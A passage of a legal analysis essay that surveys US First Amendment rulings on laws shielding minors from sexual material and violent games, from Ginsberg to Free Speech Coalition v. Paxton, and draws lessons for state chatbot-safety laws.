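# What failed child-protection media laws teach about regulating conversational AI

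## Background: how courts test laws that limit speech to protect children

A U.S. law that limits what people may say, publish or read must satisfy the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech. Since the 1990s legislatures have passed laws to keep children away from sexual websites, violent video games and, more recently, social media, and judges have struck down or blocked many of them for restricting too much speech. States are now passing similar laws for AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Judges will apply the same tests to these laws that they use for books, films and websites.

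Chatbots are now an ordinary part of American adolescence. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports from a nationally representative survey that 77% of teens had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. More than a third of nine-year-olds had too, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Much of the use is routine. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of people aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025, 57% had used chatbots to look things up and 54% for help with schoolwork. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports the more intimate use that worries parents.

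In October 2026 the litigation group Tech Justice Law (2026) sued OpenAI on behalf of the family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15 after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family alleges that the program, unprompted, led him into philosophical exchanges that persuaded him life was suffering. OpenAI has not yet responded to the allegation in court. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued the company the same week, chiefly over assurances of safety that the states call unfounded. Character.AI, whose users converse with invented characters, has already settled claims against it, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

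Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted a dozen states with companion chatbot laws by September, three of which had laws already in force. The Future of Privacy Forum counted nearly 100 state bills for the year in its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects that many of these bills copy age checks, content restrictions and bans from social media law. Those measures have fared badly in court. More than 20 states have passed laws that require or encourage some check on users' ages, and judges have blocked a number of them, as Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* while arguing for such laws.

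### Whose freedom the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment restricts federal and state governments, not private companies. A chatbot company can refuse to write sexual text for teenagers without violating the Constitution. A constitutional question arises when a legislature requires companies to refuse. One can also arise when a court orders a company to pay damages for something it published, because courts are part of the government.

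Children have speech rights, which are narrower than adults' mainly for sexual material. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court let a state ban the sale to minors of sexual magazines that adults could lawfully buy. The Court has refused to extend that permission to other subjects, and in 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), obscenity is the only category in which the Court has so far let legislatures set different content limits for adults and minors. A state therefore cannot ban a fifteen-year-old from reading about war, suicide or drugs merely because of the reader's age.

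Freedom of speech includes the right to receive speech. This right often decides cases about child-protection laws, because those laws tend to restrict adults too. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Court held that a state may not forbid adults to read whatever is unsuitable for children. The right also matters for chatbots because a user may claim it even when it is unclear whose speech a reply is, or whether it is speech at all. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to accept the company's argument that its chatbot's replies are speech.

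### Protected speech and content-based laws

Most expression is protected speech, and the government may restrict it only if the restriction passes a demanding court test. The few unprotected categories are usually listed as obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech that forms part of a crime. A legislature cannot add a category by deciding that some kind of speech does more harm than good; it has to show a long tradition of restricting that kind of speech.

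A work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, morbid or shameful) interest in sex, shows specified sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Material is obscene for minors if it meets the same conditions judged from a minor's point of view. A sex education book with frank drawings is therefore generally protected even for a twelve-year-old, because it has serious value for that reader.

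If the speech is protected, the judge next asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies or not depending on the speech's message or subject. A limit on loudspeaker volume is content-neutral, but a limit on loudspeakers that carry political messages is content-based. A limit on loudspeakers that criticize the mayor also discriminates by viewpoint, which courts treat as worse.

### Three tests and one comic shop

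Suppose that a town council, alarmed by horror comics, bars everyone under 16 from the local comic shop.

The council has acted because of what the comics depict, so the ordinance is content-based and a judge applies strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. The town must show a compelling interest and prove that it chose the least restrictive means of serving it. Protecting children will usually count as compelling in the abstract, though the council would still need evidence that horror comics do the harm it fears. The ordinance fails the second requirement because the town has less restrictive alternatives, meaning ways to pursue the same aim that burden less speech. The shop could keep horror titles behind the counter, or parents could decide for their own children. Either would leave a fifteen-year-old free to buy a superhero comic. In internet cases, courts have often pointed to filtering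 software that parents choose to install as a less restrictive alternative.

If, instead of restricting comics, the council tried to reduce truancy by barring anyone under 16 from shops on the main street during school hours, the comic shop would lose some young customers, but for a reason unrelated to its stock. A judge would apply intermediate scrutiny to the free speech challenge, so the town would need an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and could not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. It would not have to choose the least restrictive rule. The judge would probably uphold the ordinance, but would probably strike it down if the council extended it to evenings and all of August, when there is no class to miss.

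Finally, the council forbids the shop to sell children under 16 any comic that is obscene for minors, and restricts no other comics. The material is unprotected speech for those children, so the rule only has to pass rational-basis review. This test requires a reasonable link between the rule and a legitimate aim, and almost every law passes it.

The hard case is a law that makes a shop check identity cards before selling comics that are off limits to minors. Adults have a right to buy those comics, and they must now show a card first. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) settled which test applies to the online version of this rule, a Texas law that requires many pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. The trial judge had used strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filters.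 The appeals court had used rational-basis review and lifted the block. The Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, reasoning that the state was regulating speech unprotected for minors and burdened adults only incidentally. Under that test, Texas did not have to choose the least restrictive means, so the availability of filters no longer mattered much.

The choice of test largely determines whether a law survives, which is why so much argument in these cases concerns classification. But the three dissenters in *Paxton* wanted strict scrutiny and still thought that a law like Texas's might well survive it. Commentators also disagree about how widely courts will apply the middle test. The Harvard Law Review's *Constitutional Law Leading Case* predicts that the decision will have limited effect, because no other kind of content is unprotected for minors and protected for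 adults. The Congressional Research Service allows for a wider reading, under which any law aimed at unprotected speech might get intermediate scrutiny for its side effects on protected speech. The narrower reading fits the Court's reasoning better, because the argument in *Paxton* starts from states' long-held power over children's access to sexual material.

States sometimes try to avoid strict scrutiny by claiming that a law regulates something other than speech. Colorado banned licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and defended the ban as a regulation of treatment. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for a counselor who used only conversation. It held that the law, as applied to her, regulated speech based on viewpoint, and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply stricter review. Howe (2026), in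 *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*, reads the opinion as a strong hint that the ban will fail. Two justices in the majority added that a law restricting speech on a subject without taking sides would pose a harder question. Most rules about what a chatbot may say to a distressed teenager will probably raise that harder question.

### Overbreadth and vagueness

A law with a lawful target is still overbroad if it also restricts a substantial amount of protected speech. For example, a town may keep children from comics that are obscene for minors, but an ordinance that bars children from a whole shop because one shelf holds such comics is overbroad, because it also keeps them from the protected material on the other shelves.

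If the council instead bans the sale of "unsuitable" comics to children, the problem is vagueness. The shopkeeper cannot tell what the ordinance forbids, and the police can decide case by case. Courts are stricter about vagueness when a law limits speech, because a seller who fears a fine will remove every doubtful title, including comics the council never meant to ban. Both defects tend to appear in child-protection laws because people easily agree on a standard like "harmful to children" but find it very hard to define.

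### How a chatbot differs from a shop

A chatbot writes each reply when the user asks for it, so it has no stock of material for an inspector to read, as a comic shop does. Its developers train a model on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Before each conversation, the developer also supplies instructions that the user generally does not see. In a companion chatbot, these may describe a character's name and temper. The model uses the instructions and the conversation so far to compute how likely each possible next piece is, selects one, adds it to the reply, and repeats until the reply is complete. Selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. By contrast, a book has the same words for every reader, and a social media feed is a selection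 of posts that mostly come from other people. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) points out that this leaves rules such as Texas's, which covers sites where more than a third of the material is sexual, with no fixed body of material to measure.

### Attacking all of a law or part of it

Challengers have to decide how much of a law to attack. They can bring a facial challenge to strike the law down in all or most of its uses, or an as-applied challenge only to stop the state from enforcing it against one party. The comic shop could ask a judge to void the whole ordinance, while a fifteen-year-old who wanted a comic-book history of Rome could ask for an exemption that covered only her purchase. Kaley Chiles, the Colorado counselor, brought an as-applied challenge. She accepted that the state could ban physical techniques and objected to the law only as it applied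 to her talk therapy, so she didn't have to prove anything about other counselors.

Trade associations usually bring a facial challenge, which attacks the whole law, and this has become harder. Georgia requires social media platforms to verify users' ages and to refuse accounts to children under 16 without a parent's consent. NetChoice, an association of internet companies, challenged the law this way and won an injunction, which a federal appeals court lifted on October 15, 2026. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) explains that the challenger must show, with evidence about everything the law covers, that a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional when weighed against its legitimate ones. NetChoice had named a few well-known sites and had not supplied a full list of its own affected members. The trial judge had also found Georgia's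 phrase "commercially reasonable" age checks too vague, but the appeals court set that ruling aside because NetChoice had never made the argument. Neither ground establishes that the law is constitutional.

A facial challenge to a chatbot law may be even harder to document, because the same product can help with algebra and simulate a boyfriend, and a court would want to know how the law treats both uses.

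### What it means for such a law to fail

Laws fail in different ways, and some failures are stronger evidence than others. A court may strike down a law for good, as the Supreme Court did in 1997 with two provisions of the Communications Decency Act, the first federal law against indecent material online. A court may instead interpret a law so narrowly that it survives but covers much less. Courts can also refuse a narrow reading. In *Chiles*, Colorado proposed one for its ban only when the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, which rejected it because it would have made much of the statute's wording pointless. A legislature may also repeal a law, sometimes to replace it with one more likely to survive in court.

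Many of the recent defeats are preliminary injunctions, court orders that block a law while the case goes on. Judges grant them based largely on who is likely to win, using whatever evidence the parties have gathered by then, so the outcome can change. A court blocked the Texas age-check law in 2023, for example, but the Supreme Court upheld it two years later.

States' victories can also be provisional. In July 2026 the Supreme Court let Texas enforce a law that requires minors to have a parent's permission to download most apps, but only while the suits against it continue (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*). An appeals court ruling may not be final either. NetChoice lost in June over Ohio's parental-consent law for social media and is preparing to take the case to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS*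 (2026). Any count of blocked laws can therefore become outdated. Georgia's law, for example, would have been included in a count made in September 2026 but not in one made at the end of October.

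## Laws against sexual material: from the Communications Decency Act to Texas's age checks

Between 1989 and 2004, Congress repeatedly lost all or part of Supreme Court cases over laws meant to protect children from sexual material. These ought to be the easiest child-protection laws to defend, because states have more power over what children may see when the subject is sex than on any other subject. The justices accepted that protecting children was a good enough reason to act, but they objected that the laws limited what adults could say or see, and sometimes what parents could decide for their children.

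### A magazine sale on Long Island

Sam Ginsberg and his wife ran a stationery shop and lunch counter in Bellmore, New York. On two days in October 1965 he sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. The magazines were not obscene for adults, but a new state law made it a crime to knowingly sell sexual pictures to anyone under 17 if the pictures were "harmful to minors." The statute defined that phrase much as courts now define material that is obscene for minors, except that the pictures had to lack any redeeming social importance for minors, whereas courts now require only that the material lack serious value for them.

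In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld Ginsberg's conviction by 6 votes to 3. Ginsberg had argued that the right to read about sex could not depend on the reader's age. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that obscenity lies outside the First Amendment and that a state may consider the audience when it decides what is obscene. New York therefore needed only a rational basis for thinking the magazines harmful. The legislature had declared that such material impairs the moral development of the young. Brennan doubted that this was an accepted scientific fact and noted that researchers had neither proved nor disproved a link, but he upheld the law because the belief was not irrational.

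The Supreme Court upheld the whole statute, including its definition of "harmful to minors." New York's highest court had struck down an earlier version as vague, but the new wording followed the Supreme Court's account of obscenity closely enough to give sellers fair notice. The law also had modest effects. Ginsberg could still stock the magazines and sell them to adults, parents could buy them for their children, and a seller who had honestly tried to learn a customer's age could plead a mistake. Later legislatures tended to copy the phrase "harmful to minors" but leave out some of the law's other provisions.

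### Sexual telephone services

In 1983 a New York company, Carlin Communications, began to offer what newspapers called "dial-a-porn." Callers heard a recorded description of real or simulated sex. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2d Cir. 1984), the service took 800,000 calls a day in May 1983. The next most popular recording, horse-race results, drew 79,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Ways Sought to Restrict Access to 'Dial-a-Porn'* reported that many parents learned of the service from unusually large telephone bills.

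The recordings lasted two minutes at most, and the caller could only listen. On live lines, a caller paid by credit card and talked with a person. Carlin also sold an "interactive program" in California that seems to have connected callers with one another, since the company assured the California Public Utilities Commission (1987) that its advertisements warned of disconnection if there was no "matching caller." A chatbot resembles the recorded lines in that a machine supplies the words, and the live lines in that the words respond to what the user has just said. The federal statute treated recorded and live lines alike, because it covered any message that a person made "directly or by recording device."

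Congress first acted in 1983, when it made it a crime to send obscene or indecent telephone messages to minors for commercial purposes. "Indecent" material is sexual and offensive but falls short of obscenity, so adults have a right to it. Congress also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting, to write rules for screening out children, and companies that followed the rules would have a defense. The commission's first rule let recorded services operate only between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. Eastern time, and let live services operate at any hour if they took payment by credit card first. The Second Circuit set aside the limit on hours because it shut adults out during the day, while any teenager with access to a telephone could still call at night.

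The commission next proposed access codes, which a company would mail to customers after checking a written application for proof that they were at least 18. The court sent this back because the commission had not properly considered equipment that would let households block the calls themselves. A third set of rules allowed credit cards, access codes, or scrambled messages that could be heard only with a device sold to adults. The Second Circuit accepted these in January 1988 as feasible and effective. Three months later Congress abandoned this approach and banned indecent commercial messages to people of any age.

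Sable Communications, a Los Angeles provider, sued. In *Sable Communications of California, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the ban on indecent messages was unconstitutional, while six upheld the ban on obscene ones. The law limited adult telephone conversation to what was fit for children, and Congress could have kept the rules it had just discarded. The government argued that enterprising teenagers would get around the rules' access codes and credit cards. Justice White replied that nobody had tried the rules for long enough to know. Congress had gathered no evidence that they would fail, and a federal prosecutor had told a House subcommittee that they would almost eliminate calls from minors.

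The government also relied on *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), in which the Court had let the commission act against an indecent daytime radio broadcast. White distinguished that case partly because a radio listener can hear a broadcast by accident, whereas a caller has to dial a number and is willing to pay. A person who opens a chatbot and types a question is closer to the caller, although the reply can still contain material the user didn't ask for.

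Justice Scalia joined the opinion but pointed out that it rested on a value judgment. No screening rule is foolproof, so someone has to decide how many children may get past it before a ban becomes reasonable. He thought the answer should depend on how explicit the permitted material is. The majority gave no number, and later courts haven't either.

Congress regulated again within five months. The Helms Amendment of 1989 required telephone companies that collected the charges for sexual phone services to block those services unless a subscriber asked for them in writing. A provider could avoid the blocking by billing customers itself, and could protect itself from prosecution by using credit cards, access codes or scrambling. The industry argued that leaving the lines open and letting parents request a block would be less restrictive. Two appeals courts rejected this argument in 1991. In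 *Information Providers' Coalition for Defense of the First Amendment v. FCC*, the Ninth Circuit accepted the FCC's evidence that existing blocks often missed long-distance calls and that few households would use them. It added that parents usually ask for a block only after finding a child's call on the bill.

In *Dial Information Services Corporation of New York v. Thornburgh* (1991), the Second Circuit considered figures from New York, where free blocking had been available for more than two years. Subscribers had used it on only 4 percent of the 4.6 million residential lines that could reach the adult numbers, and half of households did not know that the services existed or that they could block them. The court held that voluntary blocking did not work, so the government was free to reject it even if it was the less restrictive method. The court also accepted the commission's definition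 of "indecent," which covered only patently offensive descriptions of sexual or excretory activities or organs.

The rule burdened adults. Experts told the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1991) that it could destroy an industry that depended on impulse calls. But the adults affected were customers of businesses that sold only sexual messages, and they could keep the service by filling in a form.

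### The Communications Decency Act

In 1996 Congress tried to do the same for the internet. The Communications Decency Act made it a crime to knowingly send an "obscene or indecent" message to someone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material online where someone under 18 could see it. Violators faced up to two years in prison. People who required a credit card or adult access code, or took other effective steps to keep minors out, had a defense. The Department of Justice argued that Congress had taken these defenses from the telephone rules, which the courts had already upheld.

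In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent and patently offensive material. Justice Stevens wrote for seven justices. Justice O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the law was invalid in nearly all its uses but would have kept it for cases in which an adult knows that everyone receiving the message is a minor. Such cases were uncommon in the chat rooms of 1997, where many people talked at once. They would be common with companion chatbots, which usually have one user at a time, if the companies knew their users' ages.

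Stevens compared the Act with the New York law in *Ginsberg* and found it broader at almost every point. New York had restricted only sales, while the Act also applied to nonprofit groups and to individuals who earned nothing from what they wrote. New York let parents buy the magazines for their children, but under the Act a parent's consent made no difference. Stevens wrote that a parent who e-mailed information about birth control to a 17-year-old child at college could go to prison if people in the college town found the message patently offensive.

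The Act's terms were also poorly defined. Congress did not define "indecent," and it used "patently offensive" in the other provision without explaining how the two terms differed. Neither provision made an exception for material with serious value, although the obscenity tests for adults and for minors both do. Stevens doubted that a speaker could safely assume the Act permitted a serious discussion of birth control, homosexuality or prison rape. Speakers who risk prison may avoid such subjects altogether. The Court based its decision on the First Amendment and did not rule separately on whether the wording was too vague for a criminal law.

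The telephone defenses did not save the Act because they relied on conditions that the internet of 1997 lacked. A dial-a-porn company already charged its callers and knew exactly what it was selling. Most people who wrote online had no billing system, and the trial court found that they could not afford to check ages. Nobody in a chat room or newsgroup could tell how old the readers were, and a large audience would nearly always include a minor, so adults could comply only by saying nothing unfit for children. The government pointed out that the Act required the speaker to know that a minor was present. Stevens replied that any opponent could then silence a conversation by logging on and announcing that a 17-year-old was there.

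The ban on obscene messages survived because the challengers had not attacked it and the Court could strike out "or indecent" and leave the rest of the phrase intact. The Court also mentioned that Congress might instead have required labels that help parents control what reaches their homes, allowed for parental choice, exempted material with artistic or educational value, or treated commercial websites differently from chat rooms.

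### Cable television and the households that never asked

The 1996 statute that contained the Communications Decency Act also regulated sexual cable channels. Cable companies scrambled these channels for households that had not paid for them, but some pictures or sound sometimes got through. The law required companies either to scramble the channels completely or to show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Complete scrambling was expensive, so most companies chose the time limit. In their areas, adults who had paid for a channel could not watch it for two-thirds of the day. The loss was substantial, because 30 to 50 percent of the viewing of adult programming took place before 10 p.m.

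Under another, milder section of the statute, any subscriber could ask the cable company to block a channel completely at no charge. The government said this approach had failed because fewer than 0.5 percent of subscribers had asked during the roughly 14 months when it was the main protection in force.

In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Court struck down the time limit 5 to 4. Justice Kennedy accepted the figure but gave three possible explanations for it: blocking might not work well, parents might not have heard of it, or they might not have had a problem with stray signals. The government had to prove that the actual reason justified the time limit, and it had not. It had no good survey of how many children saw or heard the programs, and nobody had properly advertised the free blocking. Kennedy would not presume that well-informed parents would do nothing.

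Justice Breyer, for the dissenters, thought the majority had ignored children whose parents were absent or inattentive. He argued that an alternative should count only if it protects children about as well as the law does, and that a scheme requiring parents to telephone does not help children whose parents never call. The request-only scheme in *Playboy* stayed in force.

*Playboy* is hard to reconcile with the telephone cases of 1991. In New York 4 percent of lines had a block, several times the cable figure, and the Second Circuit took this as proof that voluntary blocking did not work. The Supreme Court found the lower cable figure inconclusive. The two laws did place different burdens on adults. A telephone customer could get the service at any hour by sending one written request, while a cable customer in most places could not get the channel in the daytime at all. Even so, after *Playboy*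 a legislature could no longer rely simply on parents' failure to use a blocking tool. It had to show why they had not used it, and preferably to have told them about it first.

### Virtual images and library computers

In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment does not protect child pornography, even when it is not obscene, because producing it requires abusing a child. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaged in sexual conduct. The ban therefore covered computer-generated pictures, as well as films in which adult actors played teenagers.

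In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down that extension, with six justices voting against the ban on wholly virtual images. Kennedy wrote that the 1982 decision depended on how the material was made, and that making a virtual image injured no child. The law could not be justified as a ban on obscenity either, because it applied whether or not a work was offensive or had value as a whole. Read literally, it covered some film versions of *Romeo and Juliet*.

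The government also argued that abusers might use virtual images to persuade children to take part in sex, and that the images might stimulate abusers' own desires. Kennedy answered that an abuser can also misuse cartoons, video games or candy, and that the government may not ban speech merely because it might encourage a crime at some indefinite time. The government warned too that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a particular picture showed a real child. Kennedy replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

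Justice Thomas agreed with the result but left open whether he would vote differently if technology made it impossible to prosecute people for images of real children. Image generators have made that question much more pressing than in 2002. A provision against altering innocent photographs of identifiable children survived because nobody had challenged it. In 2003 Congress passed a narrower ban on computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor and a separate ban on obscene images of minors, including drawings.

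The decision limits a legislature's power to restrict speech on the grounds that it might lead someone to do harm later. It did not protect material that is obscene or that records the abuse of a real child.

Congress had more success when it attached conditions to funding. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 required public libraries that took certain federal grants or discounts to install filters on their computers. The filters had to block obscene images and child pornography for everyone, and images harmful to minors when a minor was using the computer. A trial court struck the law down because the filters also blocked many harmless pages.

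In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6 to 3, though without a majority opinion. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, said that libraries have always chosen what to stock, that most leave pornography out, and that Congress may decide what its grants pay for. A library that disliked the condition could refuse the money. Justices Kennedy and Breyer supplied the other two votes, partly because an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a site or turn off the filter. Kennedy added that adults could sue if a library failed to do so promptly. The ruling gives a legislature a good deal of room to set conditions when it pays for children's access, for example through schools and libraries, but no authority over a private company that takes no public money.

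### Why the second attempt at an internet law failed

Congress had meanwhile rewritten its internet law to answer the objections in *Reno*. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 applied only to commercial material on the web and protected children under 17 instead of under 18. It replaced "indecent" with "harmful to minors," defined much as in *Ginsberg*, with an exception for material with serious value for minors. Sites that required a credit card or other proof of age had a defense to prosecution. Violators faced up to six months in prison and a fine of up to $50,000.

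The new law still covered material that adults had a right to see, so a trial judge in Philadelphia applied strict scrutiny and blocked it. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Supreme Court left the injunction in place, 5 to 4, because the government had not shown that the law was likely to work better than filters.

Kennedy explained why filters restrict less speech than the Act. Parents install them on a child's computer, where they limit what the child receives without making it a crime to publish anything. Adults without children can view the material without identifying themselves, and parents can do the same by switching the filter off. Filters might also protect children better. About 40 percent of the harmful material came from abroad, beyond the practical reach of American prosecutors, and some minors had credit cards they could use to pass age checks. Filters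 could cover e-mail and chat, which the Act did not. A commission created by Congress had rated filters more effective than age checks.

In a dissent that Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice O'Connor joined, Justice Breyer pointed out that filters already existed when Congress acted, and that Congress had found this situation inadequate. A court can nearly always call the status quo less restrictive than a new law. Filters also cost money, miss some pornography, block some innocent pages, and protect only children whose parents install them. Kennedy answered that Congress could change the status quo by paying for filters, as it had done in libraries, and by encouraging parents to use them. This answer is persuasive as law, since strict scrutiny puts the burden on the government, but it does not show that encouragement would have reached the families Breyer was concerned about.

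The justices sent the case back for trial because the facts about internet technology were five years old. The trial court permanently blocked the law in 2007, an appeals court agreed in 2008, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2009, so the law never took effect.

For two decades, the standard argument against online age checks was that parents could use filters instead. Filters suit websites well because they can compare a page with a list of addresses or forbidden words, but they suit chatbots less well. Blocking a chatbot's address also blocks its help with algebra, and an outside program may not be able to judge a reply the chatbot has only just generated. Parents would probably need controls inside the chatbot, which only the company can build.

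### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

In 2023 Texas passed a law that borrowed the Child Online Protection Act's definition of sexual material harmful to minors and, like that act, applied only to commercial publishers. It covers a website, including a social media platform, if more than one-third of its material meets that definition. Such a site must confirm that each visitor is at least 18, using government identification or transaction records. A site that fails to do so risks a fine of up to $10,000 a day, according to Easley (2026), in *Screening Speech*. The one-third threshold is a crude way to separate pornographic sites from general ones. A site with 30 percent sexual material is exempt, however large it is, while a small site with 40 percent must check every visitor.

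The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the age checks in June 2025 by 6 votes to 3. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that states have long barred children from sexual material, and that the power to set an age limit includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for identification. He concluded that nobody, adult or child, has a right to see material that is obscene for minors without first proving their age. In his view, a law that demands proof therefore burdens adults only incidentally, as a side effect of keeping children out, and calls for intermediate scrutiny.

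Thomas also had a practical reason for rejecting strict scrutiny. Most states require shops to check the age of people who buy sexual material in person, and hardly anyone thinks this is unconstitutional. If strict scrutiny applied online, it would have to apply in shops too. Judges would then either strike down the shop rules or uphold them and so weaken a test that almost no law is supposed to pass.

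Thomas then had to explain four earlier cases in which the Court had applied strict scrutiny: *Sable*, *Reno*, *Playboy* and the 2004 *Ashcroft* decision. He said that they all concerned laws that banned adults as well as children from the material. That explanation fits *Sable*, where Congress had outlawed the calls entirely. It fits the 2004 case much less well, because the Child Online Protection Act let adults see the material if the site checked their age. Thomas answered that the Act made publication a crime and treated an age check only as a defense. This difference matters to a publisher, who would have to prove the defense in court after being charged, but not to a visitor, who has to show a card under either the Act or the Texas law.

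Thomas also noted how much had changed since those cases. According to the Harvard Law Review, he observed that 95 percent of American teenagers now have access to a smartphone. Age checks had also become routine, and some pornographic sites had used them for years. The Congressional Research Service quotes him as accepting that filters might be "equally or more effective" than age checks, but under intermediate scrutiny Texas was still free to choose the checks.

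Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, agreed that Texas may keep children away from pornography. She objected that the law singles out speech by its content and then burdens adults who want to see it. In her view this restricted speech directly, unlike a law about something else that incidentally affects a speaker. The burden was also greater than showing a card to a shop assistant, who glances at it and hands it back, because a website can record who watched what and might sell the record, lose it to hackers or have to give it up to a court. She would have required Texas to show that it had limited no more adult speech than necessary, a test she thought it might pass.

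Kagan's argument about precedent is stronger than the majority's. But the majority had a fair point about shops, and the internet of 2025 gave it better evidence on age checks than the Court had in 1997 or 2004. Both lower courts ruled against a second provision of the Texas law, which required the sites to display warnings about the alleged harms of pornography, and the Supreme Court did not consider it.

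### How far the Texas ruling reaches

The decision had an immediate effect on the regulation of pornography. The Heritage Foundation, in *Time for States and Congress To Follow Texas in Protecting Children*, welcomed it as closing a loophole and counted 23 other states that could now enforce similar laws. A federal appeals court soon directed a ruling for Indiana, whose law was nearly identical to Texas's.

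Lawyers disagree about everything beyond that. The Harvard Law Review expects a limited effect because only sexual material is unprotected for children and protected for adults. Its example is a hypothetical law requiring adults to prove their age before buying violent video games. Thomas's argument depends on a state's power to keep material from children, and the Court denied states that power over violent games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Review thinks such a law would fail even under intermediate scrutiny, for lack of evidence of harm.

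The Review also supports its calm view of *Paxton* with a precedent. In the 1970s the Court let Detroit apply special zoning rules to adult cinemas on the theory that they attracted crime, and scholars feared that governments would use the same theory against all sorts of speech. The Court has so far confined it to sexual businesses. Opponents of age checks often read *Paxton* as similarly limited. The EFF, a digital rights group, calls the ruling a direct blow to adults' speech but says that its reasoning covers only certain sexual material and does not extend to age limits in general.

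Others are less confident. *Supreme Court Traps Itself in Muddy First Amendment Standards* agrees that the narrow reading is best but finds the Court's language unclear. Techdirt's *The Conservatives On The Supreme Court Are So Scared Of Nudity* objects to the idea that speech can be only partly protected for adults, calling it "infinitely expandable." A government could defend a burden on some kind of speech by saying that the burden was always part of the right.

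Early decisions give some support to those who worry that *Paxton* will be used outside pornography. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which a federal appeals court cited *Paxton* while upholding a state ban on gender transition procedures for minors. The law also barred health care providers from referring minors elsewhere for those procedures, and the court treated this restriction on speech as incidental to a rule about medical conduct. But the law was mainly about conduct, and the case does not show that courts will accept age checks for speech about violence, suicide or drugs.

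Even for sexual material, the age of the minors concerned may limit what a state can restrict. An article in the Cato Supreme Court Review, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), argues that the Court's opinion implies a state may not judge what is "harmful to minors" by the standard of a young child. A state that hid everything unsuitable for a six-year-old would restrict far more than the Texas law does, and would deprive teenagers of material that has value for them.

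The other concerns services that mix sexual and innocent material. On a site just over Texas's threshold, almost two-thirds of the pages may contain nothing harmful to minors. The majority found it unnecessary to decide whether such a site must put those pages behind the age check too. If it must, adults would have to identify themselves to read pages that even children have a right to read. The argument that the law touches only unprotected speech would then no longer justify the burden.

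## Laws against violent video games: proof of harm and the argument from interactivity

Legislatures also tried to extend *Ginsberg* from sex to violence. Starting in 2000, Indianapolis, St. Louis County, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, California and several other places restricted minors' access to violent video games. Game companies and retailers sued, and they eventually won every case that reached judgment. The Entertainment Software Association (2024), the publishers' trade group, lists the rulings.

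The laws failed because American law has never treated violence as an unprotected kind of speech, even for children. Judges therefore applied strict scrutiny, and no government could prove that the games did enough harm to justify a ban. The governments' most original argument was that games are interactive, because a player takes part in the killing while a reader only reads about it. Companion chatbots are interactive too, so it matters which part of that argument the judges rejected.

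### Zombies in Indianapolis

In 2000 Indianapolis barred arcades from letting unaccompanied minors play machines "harmful to minors." The council took the phrase from the New York law in *Ginsberg* and extended it to cover "graphic violence," meaning realistic injuries such as decapitation and dismemberment. The trial judge let the ordinance stand because he thought the city had a reasonable basis for believing the games harmed children. He relied mainly on two studies by the psychologists Craig Anderson and Karen Dill.

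In *American Amusement Machine Association v. Kendrick*, Judge Richard Posner (2001) reversed that ruling for the federal appeals court in Chicago. Stone (2007), a law professor at the University of Chicago, describes the central question as whether the city could treat violence like sex. Posner thought it could not, because the two kinds of law have different purposes. Governments punish obscenity because it offends people, and prosecutors never have to show that it changed anyone's behavior. Indianapolis feared that the games would make children violent, and a city that restricts speech to prevent harm needs evidence that the speech causes it.

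Nothing indicated that Anderson and Dill's two studies had used games like those in Indianapolis arcades. They had measured aggressive feelings and had not found that a game ever led anyone to commit a violent act. They also had not shown that violent games were more harmful than violent films.

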